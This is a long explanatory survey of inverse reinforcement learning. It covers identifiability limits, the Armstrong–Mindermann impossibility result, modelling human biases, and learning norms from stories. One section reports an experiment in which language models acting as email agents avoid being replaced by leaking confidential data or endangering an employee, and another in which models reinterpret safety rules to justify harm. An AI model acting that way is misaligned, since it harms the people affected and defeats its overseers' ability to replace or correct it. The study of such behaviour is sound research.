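The guarantee for noisily rational behaviour no longer holds when the environment changes, yet much of the reason for inferring a reward is to predict what people would want in new circumstances. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of his own field. A model fitted to how people behaved under one policy may fail under the next, because people adjust their decisions to the new rules. To predict how they will adjust, an economist has to know what they want.

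The old record fits both a woman who values the park at 2 and a woman who values it at −10. If the bus company changes its route so that the bus always goes to the park, the first will board it more often and the second will stop. Skalse and Abate give a similar example with an agent on a slippery grid, where trying to go right may carry it diagonally. On that grid, two reward functions both make trying to go right worth 1 and trying to go left worth −1. Once the floor is dry and every move succeeds, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

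Changing the discount factor can cause the same problem. If a machine uses each inferred reward to plan with a discount factor of 0.8, it sends two of the women through the park and the third, for whom the park route is now worth −1, along the street (last column of the table). With a potential of −200, even lowering the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.89 produces the same reversal.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when their rankings are reversed. They prove that, for any observed behaviour, some pairs of reward functions that fit it are at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment. The result holds for each of the three standard behavioural models and for any change in the transition probabilities, however slight. It also holds for any change in the discount factor,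 unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

These worst cases rely on some strange reward functions. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, reward can't be moved between outcomes, and the problem with the bus disappears. If only one transition carries any reward, potential shaping disappears too. A learner could also prefer simple reward functions, which would probably exclude that of the woman who dreads the park and is overjoyed to leave it. But Skalse and Abate point out that such restrictions help only if the true reward function satisfies them. People who hate flying and love arriving have much the same pattern of rewards as that woman, so a learner that excluded it would sometimes be wrong about real people.

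### Ambiguity that more environments remove

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity is between reward functions that are *behaviourally equivalent*, meaning that they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. They prove that, when reward depends only on the state, two functions are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They consider this ambiguity superficial because the functions describe the same incentives in different units. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the observer has not seen the agent in the right environment, so more evidence can resolve it.

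Amin and Singh treat constant reward functions separately, because every policy is optimal under them and no number of experiments can rule them out. They require an algorithm to find the right reward function only when the agent has preferences. This problem doesn't arise if the woman is noisily rational, because she would take each route on about half of her mornings if she were indifferent between them.

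Observing the walker in a second environment can separate her weight on time from her weight on trees, which her 73/27 split alone could not do. Suppose she chooses between two treeless roads of 20 and 30 minutes. If each minute of walking lowers her reward by 0.2, she will take the shorter road on 88% of walks, and if she doesn't care about time, she will take it on half of them. This split gives her weight on time, and the 73/27 split then gives her weight on trees.

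In Amin and Singh's main result, the observer can place an optimal agent in any environment with the same states and actions, as a psychologist might redesign a maze for a mouse. A small, logarithmic number of environments is enough to identify the reward function up to its units. If the observer must choose from a fixed list, greedily picking the most informative environment each time comes close to the best possible choice.

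Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that keep their choices varied. Each environment in the four-place town has its own four free numbers. If the rewards are the same in two environments, both versions of the formula must produce the same 12 rewards, which gives 12 equations for eight unknowns. These equations leave only an added constant undetermined when the environments differ enough, but if the environments are nearly identical, the equations nearly repeat and the second environment adds almost no information. Observing the same person under two different discount factors can also identify the reward.

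Potential shaping preserves the best policies on any map as long as the discount factor stays the same. This only seems to contradict these results, because the papers let the reward depend on different things. Amin and Singh define it on states, and Cao and colleagues define it on states and actions. Skalse and Abate define it on whole transitions (a state, an action and the next state), which allows potential shaping however the map changes.

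### Whether a corpus supplies enough variety

Books and newspapers describe people in more situations than any experimenter could arrange, including famines, shipwrecks, windfalls and wars. In principle, this is the variety the theorems require. A program could imitate the greedy method by searching for the passages that best distinguish between two explanations. For instance, to test whether people walk through a park for its trees, it could look for accounts of what they did after the council cut the trees down.

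But the theorems assume that the same reward function applies in every environment, and a corpus mostly describes different people in different situations. Cohn and colleagues could isolate concern for the owner because they chose which wallets contained a key. Nobody assigns people to the situations that writers describe. People who volunteer for a dangerous rescue probably differed from their neighbours before the emergency, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of circumstances from a difference in values. Biographies, diaries and long novels follow one person through many situations, but the person in a novel is invented.

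A reader also has to know what each person believed would happen, since these beliefs take the place of the transition probabilities. If the woman boards the bus believing that it always goes to the park, her choice implies something different about her values than if she knew it might not. Writers sometimes state such beliefs, but they almost never record how much a person discounts the future. Another thousand accounts of commuters choosing between a park and a street would make the 73/27 split more precise but leave the weights on time and trees as uncertain as before.

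A machine that acts can find the missing variety as it works. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh, studies a machine that carries out a series of tasks for a person. Whenever it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person demonstrates what it should have done, and the aim is to keep such surprises few. Each demonstration therefore comes from a situation in which the machine's current estimate of the reward function has failed. A program that only reads gets no such corrections, but texts do contain people's own accounts of what matters to them, which behaviour alone lacks.

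### Instructions that mark what matters

If the woman says "I go for the trees, I'm never in a hurry", we can set the weight on time to zero and work out the weight on trees from her 73/27 split. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language this way to teach a robot arm how to hand over a mug of coffee.

The robot's state consists of 19 numbers, which record the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. A demonstration in which the mug travels in a wide curve might mean that the user wants it kept away from the laptop or close to the person, or that the user likes curves. With few demonstrations, a neural network trained by ordinary maximum-entropy IRL can latch on to any of these. Hwang and colleagues add an instruction to each demonstration, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and ask the language model GPT-4o which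 of the 19 numbers matter for it. Here the right answer is the positions of the hand and the laptop, which leaves 13 numbers irrelevant. During training, they add random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalise the network if its reward changes:

training loss = IRL loss + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change)

In this formula, λ sets the weight of the penalty. The demonstrations still determine the reward, but the instruction rules out most of the functions that would otherwise fit them.

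To test their method, Hwang and colleagues simulated users who cared about up to five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. A user could like, dislike or ignore each feature, which gives 242 possible sets of preferences, excluding the user who ignores everything. They measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two new movements higher. Their method outperformed earlier language-conditioned IRL by up to 15%, and the earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as much data to perform comparably.

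Instructions can be ambiguous too. Someone might say "Stay away" without specifying from what, or just "Table". An instruction and a demonstration can each help clarify the other, so Hwang and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-5, both the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it what the person must have meant. Across six simple preferences, it recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. Training on the clarified instructions gave a 21.4% higher success rate on new preferences than the earlier method achieved with the ambiguous ones.

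They also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm, which two experts guided by hand. When the learned reward was used to choose among recorded movements, the choices fell short of the best available by 44.8% less than the earlier method's. With perfect lists of what mattered, in place of GPT-4o's, the reduction was 59.4%, and the difference is due to GPT-4o's errors. A simpler version that deleted the numbers listed as irrelevant did badly with GPT-4o's lists, because it could not recover from a wrong deletion. The task also suits language instructions, since the five features are known in advance and each has an obvious name. An instruction like "Be considerate" would be much harder to turn into a list of numbers to ignore.

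### Explanations that select a value

Instructions show a learner which features to attend to, and explanations can show it which general value lies behind a set of choices. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using cheese as an example. Developers often write a document, called a model spec, that describes how a model should behave, then fine-tune the model on examples of that behaviour. Li and colleagues add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads synthetic documents, such as memos, blog posts and case studies, that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

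The cheese experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had only been pretrained. Both copies were eventually fine-tuned on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit someone who values affordable things, someone who favours American things, and someone who just likes cream cheese. Before the fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by support for America. After the fine-tuning, the affordability copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four training runs. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly, so the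 conversations also contributed.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary one-turn conversations, so the model had to generalise a long way. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two versions of Alibaba's Qwen models took the harmful course. The comparison method fine-tunes a model on similar conversations with written-out reasoning, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

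| Model | No added training | Reasoning examples only | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Reading the documents first also cut the number of examples needed for the same result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. With very large numbers of examples, the comparison method caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods came close to zero. Explanations therefore seem to help most when examples are scarce, as expected of information that works like a prior.

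A further experiment compared three specs containing the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the values behind each rule, and the third added more detailed sub-rules at the same length. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5-32B this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with values. On Qwen3-32B the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

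These experiments don't show that a program can discover what people value, because none of them infers a reward function and the researchers wrote both the values and the examples. They do show that the ambiguity in IRL also affects language models trained on examples, and that text can resolve it. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together. The article also reports that Li and colleagues studied only one form of misalignment and did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, which puts much more pressure on a model. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, on documents and then on synthetic conversations, and found that the conversations instilled the intended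 traits robustly, even in situations unlike those in training.

The cheese conversations contain no evidence about which set of documents is correct. A model that read a false explanation would have learned the false value just as readily, and its cheese preferences would not have revealed the error. Li and colleagues gave each copy of their model only one explanation, but human writing offers several. One columnist attributes a strike to greed and another to fairness, and the strikers' actions fit both explanations.

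## Inferring values when people make mistakes

Every result in the previous section assumes that the observer knows how a person's wants produce their behaviour. Without this knowledge, an observer can explain the behaviour of the woman walking to work in very different ways. She may prefer the park and take the street by mistake on 27 mornings in 100, as noisy rationality assumes. She may prefer the street but walk through the park out of habit on 73 mornings in 100. Or she may have no preference and choose at random each morning, with a 73% chance of taking the park. All three explanations predict the same record, but a machine built to help her would act differently under each.

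### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise the problem by describing a person with a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner is the same thing as the behavioural model, and it contains all of the person's good sense, habits and biases. The observer sees only the policy, π. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π, and inferring what the person wants means picking the right compatible pair.

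Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the environment perfectly and already knows what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer would add nothing. Even so, every possible reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because it can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Suppose the reward function gives the walker −1 for each minute in the park. If the planner returns "take the park on 73 mornings in 100" for every input, the pair still produces exactly what she does.

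In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy now sums over planners:

P(π | R) = sum over planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

P(p) is the probability the observer gives each planner before seeing any behavior, and the sum can't be computed without it. Ramachandran and Amir's method in effect gives one planner all the probability. Suppose an observer allows for two. Under the ordinary one, the walker takes the better route 73% of the time, and under the perverse one she takes the worse route 73% of the time. If the observer thinks these planners equally likely, it will still consider her two possible preferences equally likely after a thousand mornings. If it gives the ordinary planner 99%, the probability that she prefers the park rises to 99% and stops there, because the observer started out only 99% sure that she usually takes the better route.

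Observing behavior in new environments could remove this ambiguity for Amin and Singh's optimal agent, but it can't here, because an unrestricted planner can also do anything in the new environments.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The perverse planner looks contrived, so one might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

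| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy for any reward function | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and acts anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |

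A machine that maximised the zero reward could do anything. One that maximised the greedy pair's reward would copy the person, including her mistakes, and one that maximised the anti-greedy pair's reward would do anything except what she does.

To see why these pairs are simple, start from any compatible pair, including the true one. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only one more short instruction to become a program for the policy. Going the other way, a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become a program for one of the absurd pairs, such as "return 1 if the policy would pick this action, and 0 otherwise". Therefore

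K(absurd pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program and c is the cost of the extra instructions.

A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about two minus signs longer, but the person's values under the new explanation are the opposite of those under the original.

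Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the absurd pairs. Neither does limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone, because each absurd pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but allows a mixture that treats the walker as indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest.

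They also argue that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to include answers to questions that behaviour leaves open. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same acts differently, and people disagree about the rational answer to well-known gambling puzzles, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument.

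Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits some planner, but their results about simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as negating a reward function take little code, and they leave it to intuition how little is enough. Their claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. They can't prove it without a formal definition of "sensible", which would already solve the problem. But their conclusion doesn't need the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were just as simple, a preference for simple explanations would not favor it over its mirror image.

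The possible harm is large. The *regret* of a machine's policy is the most reward any policy could obtain under the person's true reward function, minus what the machine's policy obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for machines with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. For example, suppose one of the walker's routes is worth 1 and the other −1, and the machine can't tell which is which. Always choosing the wrong one gives a regret of 2 each morning. Picking each route half the time gives an average regret of 1 whichever she prefers, and any other split gives more if she prefers the route it picks less often. If the machine has grounds for treating some reward functions as unlikely, its expected regret can be much lower, but behaviour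 alone doesn't supply those grounds.

### Kasparov and the missing assumptions

The learner cannot determine from observation which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs it needs about these *normative assumptions*. The problem resembles Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be.

Russell has questioned whether this matters in practice. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against IBM's computer Deep Blue. His moves are consistent with him trying to lose and winning by mistake, but Russell considers that explanation ridiculous. Armstrong agrees, but he has played chess against his young daughter while trying to lose without making it obvious, and has sometimes failed because she missed the trick he had left for her. Whether a weak move is a mistake depends on the context, and Kasparov playing for $700,000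 is a different case from Kasparov playing his daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. Since both currencies are coloured paper, a machine has to learn from somewhere that people care only about the real money.

The two positions are compatible. Russell is right that no sensible people would take the hypothesis seriously, and they can dismiss it because they already have normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's motives, so they must share many of these assumptions. The practical question is how a machine could acquire them.

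Even someone who could read a person's mind would need to know what its parts represent to infer the person's values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and judges from her cards that she will win, or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Someone who could see the algorithm in her head might find out whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if they knew which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob, and brains don't label those parts.

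### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Researchers usually supply normative assumptions by choosing a behavioural model, and every such model is wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless. If the learner assumes that people behave optimally, no error in that assumption is harmless. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will still find the best policies if, in every state, the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best action most often, whatever pattern the mistakes follow. But it will still rank all policies correctly only if its sole error is a wrong value of β.

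Errors about the person's circumstances are more dangerous. Under all the standard behavioural models, any error about the discount factor or about where actions lead, however small, can put the inferred reward function at least half the maximum distance from the true one on Skalse and Abate's scale. At that distance the two are nearly unrelated. Suppose the walker's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8. The learner might conclude that entering the park is worth 17 to her and leaving it −20. At 0.8 the park route is worth 17 − 16 = 1, which fits her 73/27 split perfectly. At her own discount factor it is worth 17 − 18 = −1, so a machine planning with that factor would keep her out of the park.

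Small errors in the record of what people do can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. If the walker's two routes differ in value by only 0.01, she takes the better one on 50.25% of mornings, so misrecording 0.5% of mornings can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward has this weakness. They add that their proof relies on agents who are almost indifferent to everything, and that a learner could reasonably exclude such agents because they are unlikely.

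These are worst cases, but Jacob Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more ordinary way to infer the wrong values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that correctly infers the goal should be right every time, but a few small errors in its model of how the person plans could bring its accuracy below 99%. Training for accurate predictions would then favour the learner that is wrong about what the person wants.

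### False beliefs and temptation

People often act on false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes that the person knew it was closed, it will conclude that they wanted a walk. In *Data for IRL*, an online summary of a research project on the data that IRL needs, a person takes a longer route because they don't know about a shortcut, and the learner infers that something along that route attracts them. Missing details in the record can cause similar errors. In another example from *Data for IRL*, an agent has to fetch a key before it can open a chest. When the record doesn't show whether the agent is carrying the key, maximum-entropy IRL places a reward somewhere along the path. A narrator can prevent such errors by mentioning things a video wouldn't show, such as that the walker had never heard of the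 shortcut.

Other mistakes are systematic, but noisy rationality treats them as random. *Hyperbolic discounting*, a common model of temptation, divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person takes $100 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. Someone with a constant discount factor never reverses their preference this way.

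*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into Bayesian IRL. The paper's program calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be for each of many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, their impatience, their level of random error, and whether they foresee temptation.

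In one example, a diner sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If the diner didn't foresee the temptation, the program infers that they value the café more than the doughnuts, since they set out for it, but not much more, since they gave in. Another diner takes a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop. The program can explain the detour by inferring that this diner has similar tastes but more foresight. If the detour passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that the diner wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

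Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In one test, the diner ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one. The program put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 59%, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This is consistent with an even split, so the test mainly shows that people don't just count choices. In another test, people wrote their own explanations for a single trip without knowing what the diner knew. They suggested false beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program agreed with them on the three most plausible explanations.

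This approach gets around the impossibility result because the program's list of possible people, which acts as the normative assumption, contains nobody who pursues the opposite of their goals. Evans and colleagues also treat human judgement as the standard of correctness and name finding an alternative as a priority for further work.

Leaving a bias off the list can lead to wrong inferences. In an example by Steinhardt and Evans, someone has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. After six days of waiting, a model that allows only for random error gives a very high probability that the person doesn't care about the task. Once they finish it, the model attributes their behaviour mostly to noise, and its estimate of how much they care returns to roughly where it began. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that the person doesn't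 care. Neither model accounts for forgetting, so either might infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it.

Modeling the wrong bias can do as much damage as leaving one out. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated how long it would take. A learner that instead attributes the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

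### Learning how people err

In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why ordinary training cannot teach a machine people's biases from data, which would remove the need for a list of them. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. Even then, he considers finding any reasonable account of what the person wants to be a wide open problem.

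A machine that learned to predict the walker perfectly would only copy her. To do better, it would have to identify which of the mornings she took the street were mistakes, and more accurate prediction doesn't reveal that. In Christiano's words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." In narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, people behave rationally enough for a simple model of error to work. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. He also thinks that describing how people fall short of their goals is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely.

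Shah and colleagues' experiments show this happening. They simulated agents that moved around small grids, seven squares of which carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network then tried to learn both how an agent planned and what it wanted. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it used the inferred rewards:

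| What the learner had to go on | Share of maximum reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumption that agents are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumption that agents are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from scratch, with no known rewards | 2.6% |
| Planner first trained to be optimal, then adjusted, with no known rewards | 86.4% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

The network that learned from scratch was by far the best at predicting behaviour. When the agents were optimal, for instance, it predicted 72.4% of their moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the network that began as an optimal planner. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Beginning from an optimal planner builds in the normative assumption that people are roughly good at getting what they want, and this assumption accounted for nearly all the difference in the quality of the inferred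 rewards.

Shah and colleagues were not enthusiastic about learned planners, because a neural network only approximates planning. With exact calculations, a learner that assumed optimality earned between 87.5% and 98.9% of the maximum reward for the six types of agent without noise, and beat the method with known rewards on all of them. For noisily rational agents, however, it earned 8.7%, while the method with known rewards earned 91.4%. All the agents were simulated, and each used the same planner for every task, which is a strong assumption about people.

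*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner or any other theory of how the behaviour came about. The training data are recordings of behaviour in many tasks whose reward functions are known. One part of the network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. An arm that always reaches for the mirror image of its target is as informative as one that reaches for the target, provided that the training examples contain the same quirk.

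They prove that, with enough data, the inferred rewards approach the average of all the reward functions that could explain the observed behaviour, weighted by probability. A machine that maximises this average does as well as possible given that behaviour. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough and finds its best possible settings, and that the labelled states cover everywhere the machine might go. Most importantly, it assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

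In simulations, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the training behaviour only showed the arm gesturing towards the target, never picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the reward-inference method came close to the maximum for every type of agent. But it needed a lot of labelled data. When the demonstrations only circled a wrong position, performance on the pick-and-place task fell from 78% with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task to 2% with 80 tasks and 100 states per task. Where the labels didn't cover part of the space, the robot sometimes found places where the inferred reward was wrongly high.

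The known rewards take the place of normative assumptions. Researchers know the rewards in a simulator because they wrote them. Nobody has a similar record of what people really wanted, so applying the method to people would require someone to judge what they wanted. Schwarzer and colleagues leave learning from estimated rewards to future work.

### Text as a source of the missing assumptions

Novels, biographies and gossip describe what people did and why, which makes them close to labelled examples of behaviour and its motives. Armstrong has proposed that language models trained on such text have absorbed the normative assumptions that people use, including those that writers never state. A machine could then infer people's goals from their behaviour by querying such a model.

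Armstrong tried this on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In one prompt, Kasparov made a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and Armstrong asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely did. In another, Kasparov made the same move against his young daughter, and the answer was that he probably cared more about encouraging her. Armstrong also described himself going red in the face and shouting insults at some people, and asked whether he wished to help them. The answer was no, but when he asked whether any context would change this, the reply was that he might be trying to make them aware of something they had done wrong.

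These tests were informal, and the one about the daughter was easier than it looks because the prompt included Kasparov's motive, which was to encourage her to play. The model only had to apply it. Armstrong said only that the model had some judgement and that later models would have more.

He added two caveats. A model that uses the words "human flourishing" fluently may not connect them to the same things in the world as people do. People also have no definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers every future situation, so a machine would have to extend these concepts as people would.

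One commenter doubted that a language model could reliably infer goals from behaviour. Text that infers people's goals from their actions is fairly rare, and often wrong or incomplete because goals are hard to put into words. Descriptions of behaviour are easier to write. The commenter suggested using the model to predict what someone with a given goal would do, then searching for the goals that best explain what the person did. This is Bayesian IRL with a language model as the planner. One problem is that the model needs the goal in words, while a machine that acts on the goal needs a function it can maximise. Another is that people's real goals may be too complicated to resemble anything in the training text.

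The impossibility result also applies to writing, because writing is a form of human behavior. All the explanations of people's actions in a library are consistent with the hypothesis that people are systematically wrong about one another's motives. Asking a language model what Kasparov wanted therefore assumes that people are mostly right about motives. This assumption is reasonable and much weaker than noisy rationality, but it still calls for caution. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values vary with something as trivial as the order of questions in a survey. A corpus therefore contains many conflicting assessments.

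A model may also learn the assumptions unevenly. Like GPT-3 with Kasparov's daughter, the Gemma model that Wu and Shi tested could use a motive given in the text, but it rarely suggested malice unprompted.

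## Learning norms from stories and moral judgements

A machine could also take its normative assumptions from texts in which someone has already judged the characters' actions. Fables and children's books exist partly to pass on such judgements. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, point out that even stories written to entertain often give heroes the virtues a culture admires and have villains break its rules. They call behaviour *normative* if it conforms to what a society expects and *non-normative* if it doesn't. A norm in this sense contains less information than a reward function, because it shows whether other people would accept an act but not how much anyone wants it or what they would give up for it.

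### Quixote: a reward function made from plots

*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) presents Quixote, a system that lets people who can't program train video-game characters by telling stories. A storyteller doesn't need to know how the game works, whereas someone giving a demonstration has to play it. But storytellers skip steps that seem obvious, describe the same event in different words and mention things the game doesn't contain.

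Harrison and Riedl started from 60 short accounts of a bank robbery, which online workers had written for an earlier project in simple sentences about a robber called John and a bank teller called Sally. Quixote groups sentences with similar meanings into *events*, such as John showing Sally his gun, and discards sentences that fit no group. It also works out the orders in which the events can happen. The 60 stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of them small reorderings of one another.

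Quixote then matches the events to actions in the game. Each word has a *word vector*, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. Adding up the vectors of the words in a sentence gives a vector for the sentence, and the same method gives a vector for an action's label. The match between an event and an action is

similarity(event, action) = average of cos(sentence, action label) over the event's sentences

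The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. An action corresponds to an event if their cosine exceeds a threshold that the researchers choose, and Quixote deletes events that have no corresponding action. Adding word vectors ignores word order, so "Sally gave John the money" and "John gave Sally the money" have the same vector.

The remaining plots form a *trajectory tree*. Plots that begin the same way share a trunk and branch off where they differ, so each path from the root to a tip is one plot. A reinforcement learning program then explores the game. It earns 2 × similarity for an action that completes the next event on a branch, and −1 for any other action. The program keeps track of its place in the tree, so John can't keep collecting the reward for entering the bank by walking in and out. It also learns the steps that the storytellers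 left out, such as getting to the bank.

The test environment, Robbery World, contained John, Sally, the police and 97 possible actions. Without stories, a program rewarded for reaching any ending had the police arrest John before he had taken anything. A program rewarded for John's escape had him open the cash register, take the money and leave without dealing with anybody. When Harrison and Riedl matched events to actions by hand, Quixote's reward function led to a robbery that followed one of the plots. With automatic matching, the result depended on the threshold:

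| Similarity required | Plots left | Points in the tree | Robbery that the program learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Showing Sally the gun counts as many different events |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much like the one with matches made by hand |
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | The police never appear |

Harrison and Riedl count a policy as consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponds to some plot in the tree. This is a weak test, because all of these policies pass it, even though they concede that most people would probably find the robbery at 0.6 unnatural.

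Harrison and Riedl also explain why Quixote is not IRL, although both produce a reward function from examples. IRL looks for the reward function that best explains the examples. Harrison and Riedl treat their stories as defining a range of believable behaviour, and they want a reward function that leads to behaviour anywhere within it. Quixote rewards advancing the plot and never estimates what John wants. A single policy controls John, Sally and the police together, so the reward function doesn't represent any one character's goals. Quixote also doesn't learn that robbery is wrong, because the stories only describe how robberies usually go.

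### A comic strip that labels behaviour

To learn which behaviour is acceptable, a program needs stories that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Frazier and colleagues used *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. In each instalment Gallant behaves properly and Goofus doesn't, so the character's name labels the behaviour. They used strips from 1995 to 2017, because manners had changed since the early ones, and replaced the names with pronouns. They trained classifiers on half of the resulting 1,387 sentences and tested them on the other half.

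Their best classifier started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It labelled 61.4% of the test sentences correctly before fine-tuning and 90.8% afterwards. Twenty workers scored 81.8% on the same task. The program had seen almost 700 sentences by the same writers and the workers had not, so its higher score doesn't mean that it understood manners better. The workers also answered a slightly different question, because their survey asked them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising. Someone who expects post office clerks to keep lost wallets might therefore mark the honest clerk as non-normative.

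Frazier and colleagues then tested the classifier on *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plot ideas for writers, and on plot summaries from science fiction fan sites. The correct labels for both came from online workers, whereas those for the comic strip had come from the characters' names. The table shows how often BERT's labels were correct. Its second column, calculated from other figures in the paper, shows how often a program would be correct if it always gave the more common label.

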